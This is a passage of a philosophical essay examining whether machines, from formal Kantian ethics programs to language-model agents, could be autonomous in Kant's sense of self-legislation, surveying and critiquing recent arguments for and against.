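But "precursor" may mean two things. If it means that human reason developed out of self-maintenance, Kant's argument is unaffected, because he doesn't base the authority of reason on its history. If it means that nothing can be autonomous unless it maintains itself, the claim is much stronger and needs a separate argument. Kant would have rejected it, since he thought God has a will but no need for self-maintenance.

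### Requiring a system to take up its norms

One can also require that a system act on its norms. Barandiaran and Egbert distinguish between establishing a norm and following it, a distinction they take from the philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem. They illustrate it with a model of a simple cell that has a metabolism and can swim up a chemical gradient. The metabolism establishes the norms, because it determines which surroundings leave the cell viable and which make it precarious. The "normative field" is their term for the changes in the surroundings that would make a precarious cell viable again. The cell follows its norms when the effects of its behaviour are positively correlated with this field. For example, a cell that needs more food follows its norms by swimming to where there is more.

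This definition gives a precise meaning to following a norm without a mind. But it concerns the effects of the behaviour, so a cell that swam towards food for some unrelated reason would also satisfy it. Kant meant his distinction between acting according to laws and acting according to the representation of laws to exclude such cases.

A stricter version would require the cell's own condition to guide what it does. Barandiaran and Rama go further and require that an agent begin an action in relation to a goal, adjust to disturbances or try another strategy along the way, and end the action appropriately. These conditions relate the norm more closely to the self, but they don't add universality. Korsgaard's tiger probably meets all of them, yet she still can't ask whether she should hunt. If "taking up" a norm means treating it as a reason that one could question, the requirement comes much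 closer to Kant, but it then depends on reason again.

### A practice of giving reasons

Perhaps the thing that persists shouldn't be an organism. In an essay for the art journal e-flux, the philosopher Reza Negarestani argues that reason has a "functional autonomy". He thinks that reason began in language and social practices, but that only reason can assess and revise it. Once people make claims and commitments, they have to deal with what follows from them. For example, someone who commits herself to equal rights for all citizens may find that she has to change her view of who should vote. Negarestani says that the rational agency behind such revisions need not be individual or biological. He also insists that being rational means acknowledging a law and not merely conforming to it, which is close to what Kant says at 4:412.

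Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, describes in more detail what a participant in such a practice must be able to do. The participant must follow its norms, commit herself to claims about how things are, and keep those commitments over time. She must also notice when they conflict with each other or with the evidence, correct them when they are mistaken, and explain herself when asked. For example, if she judges that a food truck has closed because its window is shut and rain is coming, she should withdraw the judgement when the window opens again.

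Rousse distinguishes this kind of revision from merely changing state in response to new information. A cat that hears a tin opener expects food and may stop expecting it if none comes, but it can't ask whether its expectation was justified. People can also say "You're right, I was mistaken" just to end an argument, without rejecting their claim as false.

Of the four repairs, this one keeps the most of Kant's account. Participants recognize their norms, can violate them, and owe reasons to anyone who can ask for them. It fits O'Neill's reading especially well, since she takes the authority of reason to depend on free criticism. But Negarestani stresses that norms are open to revision, while Kant thinks the Moral Law holds necessarily, so a Kantian could accept revising particular moral laws but not the principle behind them. Rousse's account is mainly about answering for one's beliefs, and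 the reasoner Kant describes at 6:26 could answer for its beliefs about what would satisfy it and still have no idea of the Moral Law.

The two accounts also differ on what is autonomous. Negarestani attributes autonomy to reason and its practices, so a practice could be autonomous even if no single participant was. Rousse requires a subject who continues through time and owns her commitments. Rousse's view is closer to that of Kant, who attributes autonomy to a will.

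More importantly, this repair relies entirely on reason, instead of persistence, to set the norms. A sect can keep a practice of argument going for centuries by teaching its members an answer to every objection, but the practice's survival doesn't show that the answers are good. A practice of giving reasons has to continue if people are to take part in it, just as a person has to stay alive to keep her promises. In both cases, persistence is necessary for meeting the norm but doesn't give the norm its authority.

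### Giving up universality

Finally, persistence theorists could openly give up the idea of a universal law. Each organism would have its own norms, and nothing would follow for any other being. This would mean giving up reason too, whereas Frey gives up a law for all rational beings but keeps practical reason, which she ties to the human form of life.

Replacing legislation by reason with persistence preserves the possibility of error, a source of norms within the system, and the literal meaning of "autonomy" as having a law of one's own, without bringing reason back in. But persistence can't explain why a person should keep a promise when doing so is to her disadvantage, or why anyone else may hold her to it. Kant needed autonomy to explain obligations of this kind.

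Moss suggests that biologists could keep using the word "autonomy" as a placeholder while they find out how organisms come to have norms. They would then be treating autonomy in organisms as Kant treated purposes in them. This is a reasonable policy for biology, but its caution comes from Kant's theory of organisms, and it does not change his moral concept of autonomy.

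## Arguments for and against a self-legislating machine

If self-legislation requires reason, a machine would have to reason to be autonomous in Kant's sense, and keeping itself running would not be enough. Several philosophers have argued that no machine could qualify, and a few have argued that one could. An argument against machines shouldn't also exclude human beings, who have parents and teachers and whose brains obey the laws of physics. It also shouldn't assume that humans make the Moral Law, because on Kleingeld and Willaschek's reading nobody does.

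### Its makers installed its law

Fedotova (2023), in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, gives the argument that probably occurs to most people first:

1. A will is autonomous only if its principle comes from itself.
2. A machine's principles and goals come from the people who design it.
3. A machine is therefore heteronomous, and since morality requires autonomy, it can't be a moral agent.

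She compares the machine to Vaucanson's automaton. In her view, surprising behaviour makes no difference, because anything a program does that its designers didn't intend is an error, which they will correct.

But human children also learn their language, manners and most of their moral opinions from adults. Kant approved of moral lessons, and in the second *Critique* he suggests telling a ten-year-old boy about an honest man whom powerful people press to slander Anne Boleyn. Barbara Herman thinks people need training to notice that a situation raises a moral question at all. Discussing Herman, Fedotova asks whether a trained will would be under outside influence from the start, and concludes that moral awareness has to come from within.

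The objection that training rules out autonomy confuses how someone comes to grasp a principle with why it has authority for her. A girl may first hear from her teacher that there is no largest prime number, but once she follows the proof, she no longer believes it on the teacher's word. Training is compatible with autonomy if it leaves the pupil able to see for herself why a principle holds, so we would have to ask whether a machine's training could do the same.

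Kant also believed that God created human beings, which seems a larger intervention than programming. Fedotova answers that God creates a person as a thing in itself, outside time, and does not cause that person's actions, whereas a programmer determines a machine that belongs entirely to the world of appearances. This may meet the objection about God, but parents, like programmers, act within time. The answer also assumes that a machine has no standing beyond the world of appearances. Kant lets a being count itself a member of an intelligible world because it has reason, and whether a machine could have reason is the question in dispute.

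If nobody makes the Moral Law, a machine could be autonomous without having made it. But the machine could still lack autonomy because the law isn't a principle of its own reason. Suppose engineers write a lending program that rejects any offer containing a false promise. If they had typed in the opposite rule, the program would have followed that too, with no means of finding anything wrong with it, so the rule's authority comes from the engineers. People also absorb bad rules, as Huckleberry Finn did, but Kant thinks their own reason gives them the means to correct such rules. The installed-law argument therefore excludes only machines that lack these means, rather than machines in general.

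### It has no temptations

The philosopher Thomas Powers suggested that a machine could be an ideal Kantian because it wouldn't suffer from weakness of will and would do whatever it had worked out it ought to do. Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, argue that the lack of such weakness counts against the machine. Kant's moral agent, they argue, feels the pull of inclination against the moral law and chooses the law, whereas a machine has no inclinations to choose against and so has no will and no autonomy.

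Chakraborty and Bhuyan's argument allows for human autonomy and doesn't depend on who makes the Moral Law. But it excludes a perfect will, which Kant considers autonomous although nothing tempts it. They could reply that they are only asking whether a machine can be a moral agent in the way humans are. That is a reasonable question, but a negative answer wouldn't show that a machine can't legislate for itself.

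They also allow that a machine might acquire practical reason by learning from its interactions with people. Kant identifies the will with practical reason, so they may have unintentionally conceded that a machine could acquire a will.

Powers's machine would not necessarily have a holy will. A holy will represents the law's requirements as good, whereas Powers describes only a machine whose output follows automatically from its rules. Some machines might also have temptations. A delivery robot, for example, might have a target for speed that conflicts with its rule about stopping for pedestrians. Whether that conflict resembles temptation depends on whether the robot in any sense wants to be fast.

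### Natural causes determine it

In *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Manna and Nath (2021) argue that a moral agent must be able to choose independently of the chain of natural causes. They conclude that AI systems can't be moral agents because these systems are deterministic and can't go beyond their initial programming.

Kant thought that natural causes determine human conduct too. Manna and Nath know this, and answer that human beings are also subject to a second kind of causality, which Kant calls transcendental freedom. But examining a machine's circuits could not show that it lacks this freedom, any more than examining a brain could show that we have it. Manna and Nath need another reason to attribute it only to people. Kant attributes it to people because they reason about what to do, so determinism alone gives us no ground for treating machines differently.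 The reading on which nobody makes the Moral Law doesn't affect this argument, which is about the freedom to follow a law.

Manna and Nath also argue that programming the categorical imperative would turn it into a hypothetical one, partly because programs consist of commands in "if-then" form. But an imperative is hypothetical in Kant's sense only if it depends on what the agent wants. "If you have promised to repay a loan, repay it" contains an "if", but the duty applies whatever the borrower wants.

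A better argument against machine autonomy is that programmers choose a machine's rules to please its users, so the machine resembles Kant's merchant, who is honest only because honesty is profitable. The comparison fits a machine whose only standard is whether its users are satisfied. But someone's purpose in making a thing need not be the principle on which it acts. A couple may have a child because they want an heir for their farm, and the child may still keep her promises for reasons unrelated to the farm.

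### It has no moral feeling

Dieter Schönecker, in a chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which he edited with Hyeongjoo Kim, starts from Kant's account of how the Moral Law moves us:

1. The Moral Law moves a finite being to act through a moral feeling, which is respect.
2. Machines have no such feeling.
3. The Moral Law therefore can't move a machine, so practical reason can't be artificial.

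Fedotova agrees, and adds that without moral feeling, using the categorical imperative would be nothing more than placing a case under a rule.

Fedotova reports a reply by Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker, who wrote another chapter in the same volume. They point out that we hold sociopaths responsible although they may lack moral feeling, and that we don't hold young children responsible although they have plenty of feelings. An emotional life may therefore be unnecessary for moral agency. Fedotova answers that moral feeling isn't sufficient but is still necessary, because it follows from being conscious of the law.

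Kant would agree with her about human beings. If some sociopaths really have no moral feeling, the argument excludes them too, and Kant could accept that. It might then be a mistake to blame them, or we might be wrong about what they feel.

The argument does not depend on anyone making the Moral Law, because it concerns how the law moves an agent. Its weakness is that human beings need respect for the law to oppose their inclinations, and a machine with no feelings would have no such inclinations. Fedotova herself notes that God feels no respect for the law. A defender of Schönecker could reply that God doesn't need the feeling because God represents the law's requirements as good, which a machine can't do. That may be true, but the machine's lack of understanding would then be enough to disqualify it, without any appeal to its lack of feeling.

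### It is not conscious or alive

Hanna argues in *On the Impossibility of Kantbots* that no digital computer could be a "Kantbot", meaning a machine that is conscious and intelligent and equals Kant's achievements in science and philosophy. He calls the idea "nonsense on stilts". His main argument is that consciousness and intelligence are forms of a whole living animal's activity, and a computer isn't a living animal. Because he counts free will and practical agency as parts of intelligence, it would follow that no computer can be autonomous.

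This argument excludes no humans and requires no assumption about who legislates. Its weak point is the claim that only living animals can be conscious. Hanna supports this claim by observing that we already know how to produce conscious intelligence, through ordinary human reproduction and growth. But this shows only that one method works. For most of history, the only known way to light a room at night was to burn something, though others were possible. The claim also requires life in a biological sense, which Kant's own definition of life does not.

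Some of Hanna's ten reasons are weaker than others. One is that Kant could pretend to be a machine, whereas a machine couldn't, because nothing can pretend to be what it already is. By the same reasoning, Kant couldn't have pretended to be a human being. Another relies on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. Hanna says that Kant could go beyond these limits, but to establish this Hanna would have to show that human reasoning is consistent and can settle questions that no program could, which nobody has done. In any case, almost nobody else could have written the *Critique of Pure Reason*, so a machine's inability to equal Kant would prove little about whether it is autonomous.

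Consciousness still matters, because on several readings a self-legislating being must be at least implicitly conscious of the principle on which it acts. In the volume on Kant and AI, Tobias Schlicht describes a dispute about what kind of consciousness Kant had in mind. Andrew Brook reads Kant as an early functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do and stays neutral about what they are made of. Henry Allison objects that treating cognition as information processing leaves out its self-conscious character. If Allison is right, a machine that only processes information is not a thinker in Kant's sense. But his requirement is self-consciousness, which could apply to any candidate, whether or not it is made of living tissue.

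### Autonomy without sentience

Self-consciousness in this sense may not require sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a being with no experiences could be autonomous. They rely on John Rawls's political conception of the person, in which a full member of society is someone with two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of her own good. They argue that neither power requires sentience and that an AI system could in principle have both, which would make it a person. They don't think that any present system has these powers, or that future systems will develop them unless someone designs them to.

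They illustrate the capacity for a conception of the good with an artist devoted to her work who doesn't care whether it makes her happy. She clearly has a conception of her good, although it doesn't refer to any feelings. An AI system might similarly aim at scientific discovery, and money for computing power would help it. The argument is persuasive, but a conception of the good isn't enough for Kant's autonomy, since the reasoner he describes at 6:26 also pursues its own good and has no idea of the Moral Law.

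The sense of justice is closer to what Kant requires. Rawls says that citizens must act *from* the principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the difference is reliability. Someone who cooperates only for strategic reasons will stop when the balance of power changes, whereas a committed citizen will continue. They conclude that a machine acts from the principles if its disposition to follow them is robust enough. The possible sources of robustness they mention include training, written constitutions and an internal monitor that intercepts forbidden actions.

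Reliable conduct isn't enough for autonomy, because a monitor could produce it by blocking a machine's outputs. If a guard stops a prisoner every time he reaches for someone else's food, the prisoner reliably doesn't steal, but he isn't acting from honesty. In *Autonomous Reboot*, White similarly says that an agent isn't autonomous in Kant's sense if it is under a "moral governor", Ronald Arkin's term for a pre-programmed guidance system in robots. One could answer that the monitor belongs to the machine, as a conscience belongs to a person. But a conscience gives a person a reason she can recognize as her own, whereas a monitor might only block an output.

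Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest a better test, which is to examine a system's internal representations to find out whether a principle caused its decision. This could expose a machine that recites a principle and acts on something else, but it wouldn't show that a machine regards the principle as binding.

Defenders of a self-legislating machine point out that Kant thought nobody could be certain that even one human action was done purely from duty (4:407), so we can't fairly demand such proof from a machine. They are right about single actions, but we doubt whether a machine can act from duty at all, whereas with other people we doubt only which motive was at work.

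Finally, they consider the objection that an AI system's values come from its training. They reply that upbringing also limits which ways of life appeal to a person, yet people can still revise their values. They think AI systems might even revise theirs more easily, because such systems are more plastic. But plasticity can also count against autonomy, since someone who adopts new convictions with every new friend isn't changing them because he has found better reasons.

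Howells-Whitaker and Lazar make a good case that sentience isn't needed for autonomy. Kant's argument from freedom to autonomy mentions pleasure and pain only as things a free will doesn't depend on. Their argument can't establish more than this about Kant's autonomy, because it relies on Rawls's conception of the person, which he designed so that citizens who disagree about the mind and free will could all accept it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that having both moral powers is enough to make a system autonomous. That may be a sensible rule for deciding who counts as a citizen, but Kant also requires that the system's law have its source in its own reason.

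### A machine that acts on universal reasons

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, defends a view he shares with Tae Wan Kim, that an autonomous machine would necessarily be an ethical one. He counts behaviour as autonomous if we can explain it in two ways, by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite has only the first kind of explanation, and so does a hiccup. But if a man holds his breath because he has heard that this stops hiccups, he has performed an action. The argument then continues as follows:

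1. Behaviour is an action only if coherent reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons that justify an action for one agent justify it for every agent to whom they apply.
3. A wrongdoer's reasons are incoherent once he applies them to everyone. For example, lying for convenience would fail if everybody did it.
4. Wrong behaviour is therefore not action, and whatever an autonomous machine does as an action is ethical.

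Hooker imagines a housework robot that has stopped washing the dishes. When its owner asks why, it says that its joints are beginning to rust and that the mechanic told it to avoid water. If the owner can routinely talk to the robot in this way, he can reasonably treat it as an agent, even if he understands its program well enough to predict everything it does.

Hooker avoids the mistake about determinism, and he is consistent about upbringing, allowing makers to choose a machine's goals in advance because nature and society do much the same to us. But his test concerns what an observer can reasonably attribute to the robot. The robot might compose the story about the rust only when asked, and the story might have had no influence on what it did. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite research showing that the reasoning a language model writes out does not always cause the action it chooses. People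 make up reasons afterwards too, but each of us also deliberates beforehand, and Kant's argument concerns that deliberation.

The claim that someone with incoherent reasons doesn't act at all is harder to accept. Kant's borrower couldn't will his maxim for everyone, but his need for money still explains his lie, and Kant holds him answerable for it. On Hooker's view, the lie isn't an exercise of agency. Hooker accepts that this leaves agents responsible only in a very weak sense, and proposes that we encourage good behaviour with incentives. But incentives can't replace the obligation that Kant's account of autonomy was meant to explain.

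The promise of safety also depends on the definition of autonomy. If the robot smashes the furniture while its owner is away, Hooker can say that it wasn't acting autonomously, but that doesn't prevent the damage. He admits that some machines built to be autonomous would behave badly, and he wants safeguards against them.

Hooker concludes that people have obligations to the autonomous machines they own. An owner may repair his robot, but he may not throw it away because he wants a newer one, or lock it in a closet against its will while he is on holiday, as long as it behaves.

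### Tonkens's dilemma

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that any attempt to build a Kantian moral agent will fail. As White sets out the dilemma, a machine that isn't autonomous isn't a Kantian agent, but people who build an autonomous one violate Kant's ethics, because they make a being that is an end in itself and treat it merely as a means. They would also owe it rights and a standing like those of human beings, which Tonkens assumes they don't want to grant.

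Kant's principle allows treating someone as a means, provided that they are not treated merely as one. A couple who hope that their daughter will take over the family bakery meet this condition if they let her decide against it. Similarly, the makers of an autonomous machine could have a use in mind for it and still respect its refusal. The principle forbids making such a being in order to own it, sell it and erase it at will. Tonkens's argument therefore rules out making a Kantian agent as a piece of equipment, but it does not rule out making one altogether.

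Tonkens also notes that a machine with a will like ours would be able to act immorally, while people who want ethical machines want them to always behave well. Fedotova considers this the more serious problem, and concludes that making such an agent would be pointless rather than immoral. It would be pointless for someone who wants a reliable tool, but people have children knowing that they may behave badly, so reliability need not be the only reason for creating a moral agent.

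White takes the opposite view from Tonkens and claims that the categorical imperative requires us to create fully autonomous artificial agents. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of Kant's ethics. We owe respect to the rational beings who exist, but Kant doesn't conclude from this that everyone must have as many children as possible. Benossi and Bernecker more plausibly hold that we may refrain from making an artificial moral agent. If we never make one, there is nobody we have failed to respect.

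A manufacturer can't get both an autonomous agent and a guaranteed servant by designing a machine to be glad to serve. Adam Bales discussed such artificial servants in 2025, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar connect his work with the worry that systems trained to be willing can't be genuinely autonomous. Being glad to serve is not itself a sign of heteronomy, since many nurses are glad to look after their patients. But a nurse can come to think that her hospital is exploiting her, and leave. If the servant can judge its own service in this way, it may refuse, and its makers would have to let it. If they have made such a judgement impossible, the servant isn't a law to itself, even if it is glad to serve.

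### Using Kant's principle without a moral agent

The philosopher Sanwoolu takes a middle position, arguing that Kant's principle can guide an AI system that is not a moral agent. Designers could, for instance, have a sales program check each offer against the false-promise test and discard any that would work only if other sellers were honest. The program would conform to the moral law without being subject to it, and its makers would be responsible for what it did. This avoids Tonkens's dilemma because there would be no artificial agent to mistreat.

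Fedotova also wants to guide machines that she thinks can't be moral, but she would use legislation instead of Kant's principle. She worries that programmers who install a moral principle must choose it on everyone else's behalf, such as when they decide which group of people a driverless car should endanger if it can't spare both. Legislation is at least public, and citizens can change it. But a program can mislead a customer without breaking any law, and a test of its maxims might catch this.

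Sanwoolu's position faces a difficulty because somebody has to state the maxim before a program can test it. Hooker considers a person who lies to the authorities to protect a refugee. He describes her aim as withholding the refugee's location. If everyone in her position lied, the authorities would stop believing such lies, but they still wouldn't find out where the refugees were, so her reason passes his test. If we describe her as lying to make the authorities believe something false, her reason fails. In a 1797 essay, Kant denied that anyone may lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. A program can compare a maxim with its universal version, but the result depends on which features of the situation go into the maxim. Herman thinks people learn to pick out those features through moral training before they apply the categorical imperative. If the program has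 no moral understanding, the people who design and use it will have to supply this judgement.

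## What existing programs do

Some existing programs apply Kant's universal-law test, so we can check how much of the judgement their users supply. Others make up rules to interpret their sensor input, and language models can state and argue about moral principles. Each of these systems does something that looks like part of self-legislation, though nobody built them to settle whether a machine can be autonomous.

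### Kant's test as a computation

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) considered three ways a computer might use the categorical imperative. The simplest is to check maxims for consistency and deduce what to do from a list of facts. Another uses nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, we conclude that a shop is open because it is Tuesday, then withdraw the conclusion when we learn that it is a holiday. The third treats deliberating as like revising one's beliefs, so a new maxim has to cohere with what the machine already accepts.

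A bare consistency check may be too weak because, according to *Deontological Machine Ethics*, it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. The lying borrower's maxim produces a contradiction only when he universalizes it. To find that contradiction, a program needs logic and also facts about lending and trust, such as the fact that people stop believing promises nobody keeps.

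*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), a reprint of Powers's essay, sets the modest goal of a machine that exhibits a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation". It adds that many human beings may do no better. That may be true of how people often behave, but on Kant's view, someone who only goes through the motions of deliberating can still do more, and her autonomy consists in that ability. A machine could meet Powers's goal without having that ability.

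### From a maxim to a verdict

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) implemented the test in Isabelle, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every step. Singh added Kant's principle, in about 100 lines, to a logic of obligation that other researchers had written for Isabelle.

In this system, a maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. Suppose a user enters the borrower's maxim: when I am short of cash, I will falsely tell a lender that I will repay him, in order to get some easy money. Singh's proof about lying then applies to it as follows:

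1. The user classifies the maxim as a lie, which means that the act involves knowingly saying something false and that the goal requires someone to believe it.
2. The user adds an assumption about trust: if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody believes it.
3. The program supposes that everyone wills the maxim. It derives that nobody would believe the borrower, so he wouldn't get the money.
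4. Kant's principle, which Singh has added as an axiom, prohibits any maxim that stops being effective when everyone wills it. The program concludes that the borrower's maxim is prohibited.

Singh follows Korsgaard's interpretation of the test, in which a maxim fails if universal adoption would defeat the maxim's purpose. This interpretation can handle acts that would remain possible even if everyone performed them. Singh's example is a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep. If all mothers did this, her own mother might have killed her as a baby, so she can't will that everyone adopt her maxim and still count on being alive to sleep.

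The program also classifies jokes as permissible, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. This answers critics who say Kant's ban on lying would forbid joking.

The program reaches Korsgaard's conclusion about the murderer at the door without reproducing her reason for it. Korsgaard argued that a murderer who hides his purpose is deceiving you, so your maxim is one of lying to a liar, and that this maxim passes the test. Singh enters several assumptions about what such a murderer would believe, and Isabelle proves that the lie is permissible. But according to a comment in the code, the proof doesn't use these assumptions, because they are too weak to produce a prohibition.

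Singh also tested the system for eight properties, such as whether its obligations can ever contradict one another. It had all eight, while an older formalization by Moshe Kroy had two and the underlying logic had none. Singh chose the tests and consulted them while writing the code, so the score mainly shows that the system does what its author intended.

More surprisingly, Kant's principle leads to an inconsistency if it applies to maxims like "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh had to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, a restriction that philosophers had not discussed. Programs like this can therefore help philosophers find gaps in a principle, whether or not the programs are autonomous.

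### What the user has to supply

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, builds on Singh's work and writes out the whole derivation of a verdict. In Olson's example, Karli wants money to travel, and considers promising to repay her friend Jan although she has no intention of doing so. The logic universalizes her maxim by replacing names with variables. Karli becomes anyone who wants travel money, and Jan becomes somebody or other:

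∀a (Wills(a, HasTravelMoney(a)) → ∃b Does(a, falsePromise(b)))

This means that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. To derive a contradiction, Olson needs three facts about the world: at least one other person wants travel money, a promise to repay gets someone money only if the lender believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody breaks them.

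If Karli wills the universal law, she wills a world in which the other person makes a false promise. In that world nobody believes promises, so her own wouldn't get her the money. But in acting on her maxim, she takes her promise to be a way of getting it. She therefore wills both that the promise is a means of getting the money and that it isn't, so the maxim is impermissible under the logic.

Olson's third fact is false, since people break promises every day and others still lend. Taken strictly, it would also make honest borrowing impermissible. Suppose Karli sincerely intends to repay Jan, but one person somewhere has made a false promise. By the third fact, nobody believes any promise, so Karli's honest promise wouldn't get her the money either. The logic's rules add background facts to what Karli wills, so the same contradiction follows.

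Olson acknowledges that promising can survive occasional breaches, and plans to add terms like "few" and "most" to the logic. That would help, but somebody would then have to specify how many broken promises destroy trust.

The logic also mishandles purposes. Olson wants it to assess why an agent acts, so that it could distinguish someone who reduces pollution out of duty from someone who does it for good publicity. One of Olson's examples is the maxim of never helping others, in order to have time for leisure. The maxim fails because everyone needs help to stay alive, and from this the logic derives a duty to help. But its definition of obligation reverses the act and keeps the purpose. The resulting formula therefore requires Karli to help someone in order to have time for leisure, although Kant's duty to help others doesn't depend on wanting leisure.

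As with Sanwoolu's sales program, someone else has to formulate the maxim. Olson points out that if we described a murder as destroying a collection of cells, the program might permit it. Singh imagines a military drone deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. Somebody has to decide that the maxim should mention the hospital. Singh suggests that programs might learn to formulate maxims, while Olson thinks the task may still require human moral judgement.

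Automating this step would not make the machine act on the resulting maxim in Kant's sense. In Singh's logic, someone wills a maxim if she performs the act in every possible world where the circumstances hold. By that definition, a vending machine that always drops a can when someone inserts a coin wills a maxim, even though it doesn't represent the rule to itself.

The law isn't the program's own either. Singh used Isabelle to show that the underlying logic doesn't contain Kant's principle, then added the principle. Singh could have added the opposite principle just as easily, as the lending program's engineers could have typed in the opposite rule. Hooker and Kim call ethics an internal constraint on autonomy, by which they mean more than a rule stored inside the machine.

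Singh's program is therefore almost the reverse of Kant's ordinary person, who can't state the Moral Law but knows it binds her. The program contains an explicit statement of the law but has no conduct of its own for the law to govern. We can see this from how the program is built, without deciding whether machines could be conscious or which reading of self-legislation is correct.

### A machine that makes its own rules

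*The Apperception Engine* (Evans, 2022) describes a program that constructs rules instead of receiving them. Evans treats the first half of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant's main work on knowledge, as a blueprint for a machine that makes sense of its sensor readings. "Apperception" is Kant's term for the self-consciousness that unites a person's experiences as hers. The program receives a sequence of unlabelled readings and has to interpret them as coming from a world of lasting objects whose properties change according to general laws.

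The Engine first connects individual items by placing one object inside another, comparing two properties, or ascribing a property to an object. It then treats the results as successive, simultaneous, or incompatible. For instance, it might find that a parcel was in the kitchen and then in the hall.

There are far too many ways to connect things like this. Six items can form 26,704 different connected networks, even if we ignore what kind of connection each one is. Kant's unity conditions exclude most of the possibilities, and Evans groups them into four kinds:

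- Containment and comparison have to produce a single connected whole. For example, at every moment there must be one object that contains all the others, so that nothing is in a space of its own.
- Other connections, such as one event following another, need the support of general judgements. The theory can't just list the parcel's positions, but needs a rule that covers the move.
- The judgements must in turn be grounded in connections among particular things.
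- The concepts that appear in the judgements must also form a unity.

Evans reports that the Engine has produced human-readable causal theories from very small amounts of data, and that it "shows promise" in a variety of experiments. These results are some evidence that Kant's conditions are useful for interpreting sensory input, but they aren't evidence that the Engine has a will, and Evans doesn't claim they are. By "thought" he says he means thought aimed at making sense of the world, not volitions or intentions.

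Still, the Engine is more like a lawgiver than Singh's program is. In terms of Kleingeld's comparison, the programmers provide the constitution (the unity conditions), and the Engine passes the statutes. Its search for order also resembles the naturalist's heautonomy.

But a rule for judging differs from a law for the will. Suppose the Engine observes a market and concludes that sellers who are short of money always lie. If one of them then tells the truth, the Engine should change its rule. But if a seller breaks the law against lying, she should change what she does, and the law stays the same. The Engine could have a perfect theory of how sellers behave without any principle for its own conduct.

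Kant moves from judgement to the will at 4:448, but that move isn't available for the Engine, because his argument concerns a being that has a will and knows that it is judging. Evans says that processes below the level of the person, not deliberate acts, unify experience. If someone tampered with the Engine's rules, it might make worse predictions, but it wouldn't disown them. The juror would disown her verdict if she learned that a hypnotist had fixed it.

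### Rules and meanings

A road sign means something only because people use it to direct traffic. Philosophers call this derivative meaning, and they disagree about whether a machine's states could ever have original meaning, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The designer of the Apperception Engine has argued that they could. His proposal treats Kant's self-legislating agent as the specification for a machine that reprograms itself.

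The argument relies on how rules can make one thing count as another. At a meeting, raising a hand counts as voting because the members accept a rule that it does. Similarly, if a machine is bound by rules it has made, those rules might make one of its internal states count as the thought that a door is open. The state would then have that meaning without a programmer having to interpret it.

But a thinker's thoughts must also be about particular things in the world, and be correct or incorrect depending on how those things are. Here the proposal draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom's interpretation of Hegel. A thinker looks back over earlier judgements and works out what they were about all along. For example, astronomers who discovered that the morning star and the evening star are the same planet could say that their predecessors had been watching Venus without knowing it.

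The argument is attractive because it doesn't require the machine to be alive. Its weak point is the claim that the machine is bound by its rules. If the chair of a meeting could decide after every show of hands what counted as a vote, raising a hand wouldn't settle anything. A machine that can rewrite its rules faces a similar problem, the paradox of self-legislation applied to meaning. The appeal to Hegel makes the rewriting less arbitrary, because each revision has to make sense of earlier judgements and fit the world. But the machine would still have to treat a conflict between its judgements as a mistake, which Rousse distinguishes from merely changing state.

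Whether such a machine has meanings of its own therefore depends on a philosophical view about what it takes to be bound by a rule, and no test score could settle it. Even if it does, it may not be autonomous. The reasoner Kant describes at 6:26, for example, means what it says but has no idea of the Moral Law.

### Are language-model agents agents?

A language model can describe a situation, formulate a maxim and work through the false-promise test in ordinary words, so its user doesn't have to enter the maxim in logical notation. Developers turn such a model into an agent, in the engineering sense, by letting it use tools and carry out long tasks. Philosophers disagree about whether this also makes it an agent in the philosophical sense.

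Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, distinguish four senses of autonomy. A laboratory that designs and runs its own experiments is self-driven. An organism that keeps itself alive is self-regulating. A being is authentic if its behaviour reflects what it has experienced and learned as an individual. A being is self-governing if it governs its behaviour by rules it has made, which is how they understand Kant's autonomy. They think self-government requires consciousness, so they base their account of agency on authenticity instead.

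On their account, an agent's actions always depend on what it has learned, what it can do and what its surroundings allow, and those actions change these in turn. A simple example is a cat that has learned that it enjoys pushing things off tables. They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but thought that combining a model with a suitable architecture and modules such as those of Coscientist, a system for scientific research, might produce one.

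Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current AI systems are agents. They contrast these systems, which pursue objectives their makers chose, with a bacterium, which continually adjusts to its environment to survive. They argue that a being must set its own goals, choose among worthwhile options, and reflect critically on its values to be fully autonomous.

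These two accounts disagree about the bacterium. Formosa and his co-authors consider it an agent in the most basic sense. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but aren't authentic, because their responses depend on the kind of organism they are rather than on individual learning. A language model that kept a lasting record of its work and learned from it might therefore rank above the bacterium on one account and below it on the other. Observing the model more closely wouldn't resolve the disagreement, since the two accounts start from different ideas of what an agent is.

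Some of the empirical arguments against language models are out of date. Formosa and colleagues say that the models respond mechanically to prompts and can't adapt to new contexts. But an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects its code is adapting, at least within that task.

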